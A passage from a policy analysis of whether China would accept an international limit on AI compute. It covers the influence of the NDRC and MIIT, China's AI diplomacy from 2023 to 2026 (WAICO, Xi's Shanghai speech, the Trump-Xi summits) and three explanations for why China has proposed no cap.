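The crackdown is also the clearest evidence that bodies that promote growth cannot block the leadership's decisions. Between 2020 and 2022 the leadership fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it had listed its shares in New York, and wiped out most of a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. If the NDRC or MIIT objected, it made no visible difference. They are therefore unlikely to be able to stop Xi from accepting a limit on AI if he decides that China needs one.

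They have considerable power over anything short of such a decision. Since the catch-up years, new regulations have had to go through what the Party calls an evaluation of consistency with macroeconomic policy, which includes their effect on business confidence. Singer and Sheehan connect these evaluations with the NDRC's rise. An economic planner could easily argue that a cap on compute fails the test. The NDRC also reportedly houses the office of a leading group on the semiconductor industry, according to Asia Society, and NDRC vice-chair Huang Ru, a microelectronics specialist, manages part of that work.

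A treaty would also depend on the ministries after it was signed. Enforcing it would require counting chips, keeping a register of data centres and refusing permission for new ones, and the NDRC, MIIT and the companies they deal with have most of the knowledge needed to do this. The foreign ministry, which would probably have negotiated the text, cannot give them orders. A reluctant ministry could ask for exemptions, define a cluster narrowly or take years over the register without openly opposing the agreement.

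The ministries' influence on a proposed ceiling therefore depends on how much the top leadership cares about it. If Xi and the Standing Committee saw an uncontrolled AI system as a threat to the Party's rule, the NDRC and MIIT would probably have to accept a ceiling and argue about the details. If the leaders were merely curious, the two ministries' objections might end the discussion, because no ministry that favoured a ceiling could overrule them.

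## What China has accepted and refused in international talks

None of the main international texts on AI that China has signed or proposed since 2023 limits how much compute a developer may use or how capable a system may be. Only one is a treaty, and its purpose is to spread the technology.

| Text | Does it bind China? | Limit on compute or capability | What it gives to development |
|---|---|---|---|
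| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | No | None | An equal right for every country to develop AI |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No | None | Little |
| UN resolution on capacity-building, 2024 | No | None | Help for poorer countries to build and use AI |
| Understanding on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Politically, not legally | None, but it rules out one use | Nothing |
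| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | No | None | More data centres, networks and power |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Yes, as a treaty | None among the published functions | Training, technology and industrial cooperation |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Politically at most | None, but it restricts military use | Nothing |

### From a UN institution to more data centres

The Global AI Governance Initiative was China's first and most open-ended proposal. In it, the foreign ministry supported UN discussions "to establish an international institution to govern AI", which MIRI quotes as a sign that China would cooperate. Such an institution could in principle inspect data centres or enforce a ceiling, but the ministry offered only to discuss it and wanted it to deal with development as well as security. The ministry also said that every country, whatever its size or strength,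 has an equal right to develop and use AI. A freeze on existing stocks of chips would plainly conflict with that right, though a ceiling that applied equally to all countries would respect it on paper.

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that humanity must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". That November China joined the United States and more than twenty other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit. The signatories agreed that AI should be safe and that many of its risks need international cooperation. The passages MIRI quotes from Zhang and the declaration don't specify a level of danger at which anyone would have to stop.

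In 2024 Chinese diplomats promoted a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, a subject on which they could win support. Capacity-building means the training, equipment and technical help a country needs to build and use its own AI. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, which means the United States let it through. Xi mentioned the adoption in Shanghai two years later (*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, 2026). Such resolutions are not legally binding, and this one asks richer countries to share technology rather than restrain themselves. No proposal for a ceiling on AI has had nearly as much support.

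China came closest to accepting a red line in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The agreement has no inspectors, and it places no burden on Chinese industry, because factories and phone makers have no use for AI that controls nuclear weapons. A laboratory could also build a model of any size or ability without breaking the agreement. It is therefore poor evidence that China would accept a capability limit, but it shows that China's leaders will agree to a prohibition in direct talks with the United States, without waiting for the United Nations.

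The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published in July 2025, suggests little support for a compute cap. According to the translation in Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, it calls on countries to build clean power, networks, "intelligent computing power" and data centres faster, and to help the Global South develop AI suited to its own conditions. It also calls for a unified system of standards for computing power. Such standards would be useful to an inspector, but their purpose in the plan is to let different countries' infrastructure work together.

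The foreign ministry renewed its call for a widely recognised framework for AI safety in the same plan. Premier Li Qiang said at that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should agree on a governance framework with "broad consensus" as soon as possible, but he did not say what it should forbid. A few large countries, including China, can block a rule that needs broad consensus.

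### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi spoke at the opening of the next World AI Conference, on 17 July 2026. The first of his four main points was development and the second was risk. On risk, he repeated the call he had made to the Politburo in 2025 for laws, monitoring and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". In the same paragraph of the speech, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a longstanding Chinese complaint about American restrictions on technology (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*).

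MIRI treats Xi's speech as a warning that AI could escape human control. Xi did ask governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and it matters that the request came from China's top leader. The Chinese wording in the bilingual text of the speech is clearer about what he wanted, and has the form "the faster AI advances, the more we must...". He asked governments to respond to faster progress by judging more precisely how strictly to regulate and by improving safeguards more promptly, but he did not suggest that they slow AI's progress.

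The official English also omits the balance in Xi's phrase *fazhan he anquan bingzhong* (发展和安全并重), which means giving equal weight to development and to safety or security. In the English version, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". A foreign reader who sees only the English could easily think that Xi had put safety first.

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) goes further than MIRI and reads China's vision as resisting AI that trains itself and becomes superintelligent. Such a policy would amount to a capability limit, but Xi mentioned neither superintelligence nor self-training systems. Chatham House is more convincing when it argues that "human control" in China effectively means control by Party bodies such as the CAC. A government with that view could still approve a very powerful system if it believed the system would obey.

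Xi's specific promises were all about development. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars. It will also set up centres for AI applications with six groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. The training offer is modest, at about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, but it is more specific than anything in the speech about risk.

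### What WAICO can do

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, in a decision that Beijing Daily published. China was the first country to ratify, and by then 38 countries had become founding members, according to Xinhua.

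Xinhua reported in July that WAICO would have three kinds of work:

- It will help countries build up their AI capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation.
- It will match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, support open-source software, and promote "AI Plus" programmes suited to each country.
- It will support the United Nations and its existing agreements on digital technology and sustainable development.

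RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, adds work on harmonising technical standards and making countries' systems compatible. Neither description includes a power to inspect a data centre, approve a training run or punish a member. Xinhua also reported that joining would not bring "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on a country's AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves some room for rules later, but a government deciding whether to join will take the sentence as a promise of few rules.

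The International Atomic Energy Agency both promotes nuclear technology and polices it. WAICO has so far taken on only the role of promoting AI. It could still become a place to negotiate safety rules, since the agreement lists global governance among its aims. But the United States is not among the founders, and any ceiling would have to cover its companies.

WAICO also fits awkwardly with China's support for the United Nations. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report, Yao Xu (2026) notes that the BRICS countries, which include China, had rejected duplication in AI governance and wanted the UN to remain at its centre. The UN had by then appointed a scientific panel of 40 experts, and in July 2026 it held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Both can assess risks and help governments talk about them, but neither is the governing institution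 that China had been willing to discuss in 2023. China instead put its effort into a new organisation outside the UN, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

Chatham House counts all 29 original members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as countries of the Global South, but The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus and Serbia among them, which the term doesn't usually include. Most of the others are African or Asian. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mainly in the Global South. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng and Chan interviewed, sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

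China has not won over every large developing country. India has joined Pax Silica. It belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization but is not among the nine countries named in that body's declaration on AI, which Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces.

### Three summits with Trump

China's talks with Washington have focused more on risk than on aid, but they have produced even less in writing. At the Geneva meeting in May 2024, American officials wanted to discuss the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials criticised American restrictions on China's AI industry. This account comes from *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article by someone who has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries. The official talks lapsed for two years after the Geneva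 meeting.

The author credits their return partly to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that can find software flaws and quickly turn them into working attacks. Washington had a practical reason to involve Beijing, because criminals could get the same abilities from a Chinese model if only the United States restricted such models. If safety reviews were slowing American releases, Washington would also want China to review its own models.

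After Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance, Ng and Chan report. They signed nothing on guardrails. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that chips Washington had licensed for sale to China had still not shipped by September. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first round of the dialogue had taken place by the time Xi was in Washington that month.

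American accounts of the 24 September summit in Washington differ somewhat. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents. But in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, Mills (2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there had been "no specific new AI developments". By Mills's account, the two countries agreed only to discuss a way of notifying each other of incidents. By late November, Amodei was praising the White House for the hotline. Officials may have finished arranging it by then, or he may have been giving them credit before they had.

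*‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the Chinese readout, Xi told Trump the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. An incident channel could also cover a system that acts on its own, but neither arrangement would limit how capable a system could be. Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

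The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). In China's account, AI should remain "always under human control", the phrase Xi had used in July. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also discussed superintelligence but did not settle on a definition.

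The most specific claim about the Shenzhen talks came afterwards from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with superintelligence, which "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). This would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. But Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026), and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). China may well have agreed, since the idea fits what Xi says in public, but a negotiator could not hold either side to it.

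At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi had come to discuss shared safety shortly after Washington tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which reduced the country's supply of compute.

### The Paris Call and the UN request

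China did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and neither did the United States, Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). France, Canada and four other countries signed it on 9 November 2026, together with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

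The list of signatories does not show whether China declined an invitation or never received one, so its absence cannot be counted as a refusal. Signing would not have limited anyone's compute. Six days earlier, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC had proposed that countries coordinate their warnings about vulnerabilities, which is close to the shared alerts in the Paris text. China had also signed the statement from France's AI summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Its absence from the Paris text may have more to do with the small group of countries involved than with what they promised.

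On 23 November Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). China does not seem to have answered him directly in the following two weeks. It could support much of the request without changing its position, since Xi had called in July for a consensus-based framework "at an early date" and a large role for the UN. Independent oversight would be harder for China to support, and none of its proposals gives outsiders a right to check what its laboratories are doing. But with Trump opposed to global rules, Beijing can endorse a framework without much risk of having to accept inspectors soon.

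### Three explanations

No American administration is publicly known to have offered China a binding cap, and the current president opposes global regulation. When Beijing dismissed a slowdown in September, it was responding to the head of a company. China has therefore never had to refuse a cap in negotiations, and the record of the talks cannot show that it would.

China did not need to wait for an American offer. It could have used its 2023 initiative, its 2025 action plan or WAICO, which it founded, to call for a common ceiling on training runs at about the size of the largest American ones. Trump would almost certainly have said no, so China could have looked responsible while giving up very little. Instead, the action plan calls for more computing power. This is the best evidence in the texts that somebody in Beijing does not want a cap, even one that would help China catch up. It is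 not conclusive, because Chinese officials may associate any talk of limiting compute with export controls.

The foreign ministry's effort to win over developing countries explains other parts of the record, such as the UN resolution, the training places and WAICO's promise of few constraints. It may also make Chinese diplomats wary of a deal with Washington alone. According to the Geopolitechs article, some analysts fear that a "G2", in which the two powers set the rules together, would damage China's standing as a voice for poorer countries.

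China's wish to win developing countries' support is a weaker explanation for the absence of a limit on training compute. Few developing countries could afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a limit at that level would affect hardly any of them. A diplomat seeking their support could even present it as a restraint on rich countries. But universities in Brazil or Indonesia might object to the stricter treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, because its inspectors would also visit small computing clusters.

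China also sets aside its role as spokesman for the Global South when it has reason to. It reached its two understandings on weapons with the United States alone. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. Free models are much of what China has to offer poorer countries, so a ban would show that China valued control of the technology more than those countries' goodwill.

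The ministries' preference for growth fits the action plan best, and parts of their programme appear in China's diplomacy. WAICO's tasks include promoting AI Plus, which the NDRC leads at home. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) lists the AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan, the NDRC's own programme for work abroad, among the main results of the July conference. The ministries' goals have thus become part of foreign policy, but the ministries may not have been the ones who put them there, because Xi has asked for the same things himself.

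All three explanations involve distrust of the United States, which may matter more than any of them. The Chinese analysts described in the Geopolitechs article doubt that Washington can talk about shared safety while it tightens chip controls. They worry that joint testing would let American intelligence collect information on Chinese companies, and they regard deep inspection of a model's weights and code as unacceptable. They doubt that an agreement would survive the next change of government in Washington. Some think the United States seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when the lead is large. Anyone who believes this would see an American offer of a cap as a sign that China was catching up, and therefore as a reason to refuse.

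China's response to an actual offer would distinguish between the explanations better than any text so far, especially if the offer combined a ceiling near 10²⁶ FLOP with access to foreign chips and no inspection of model weights. A reply that only the United Nations could decide the matter would point to the foreign ministry's priorities. If China asked for exemptions for national computing projects or state-funded research, the objection would more likely have come from the NDRC, MIIT or MOST. If China accepted, the main obstacle would have been the lack of such an offer.
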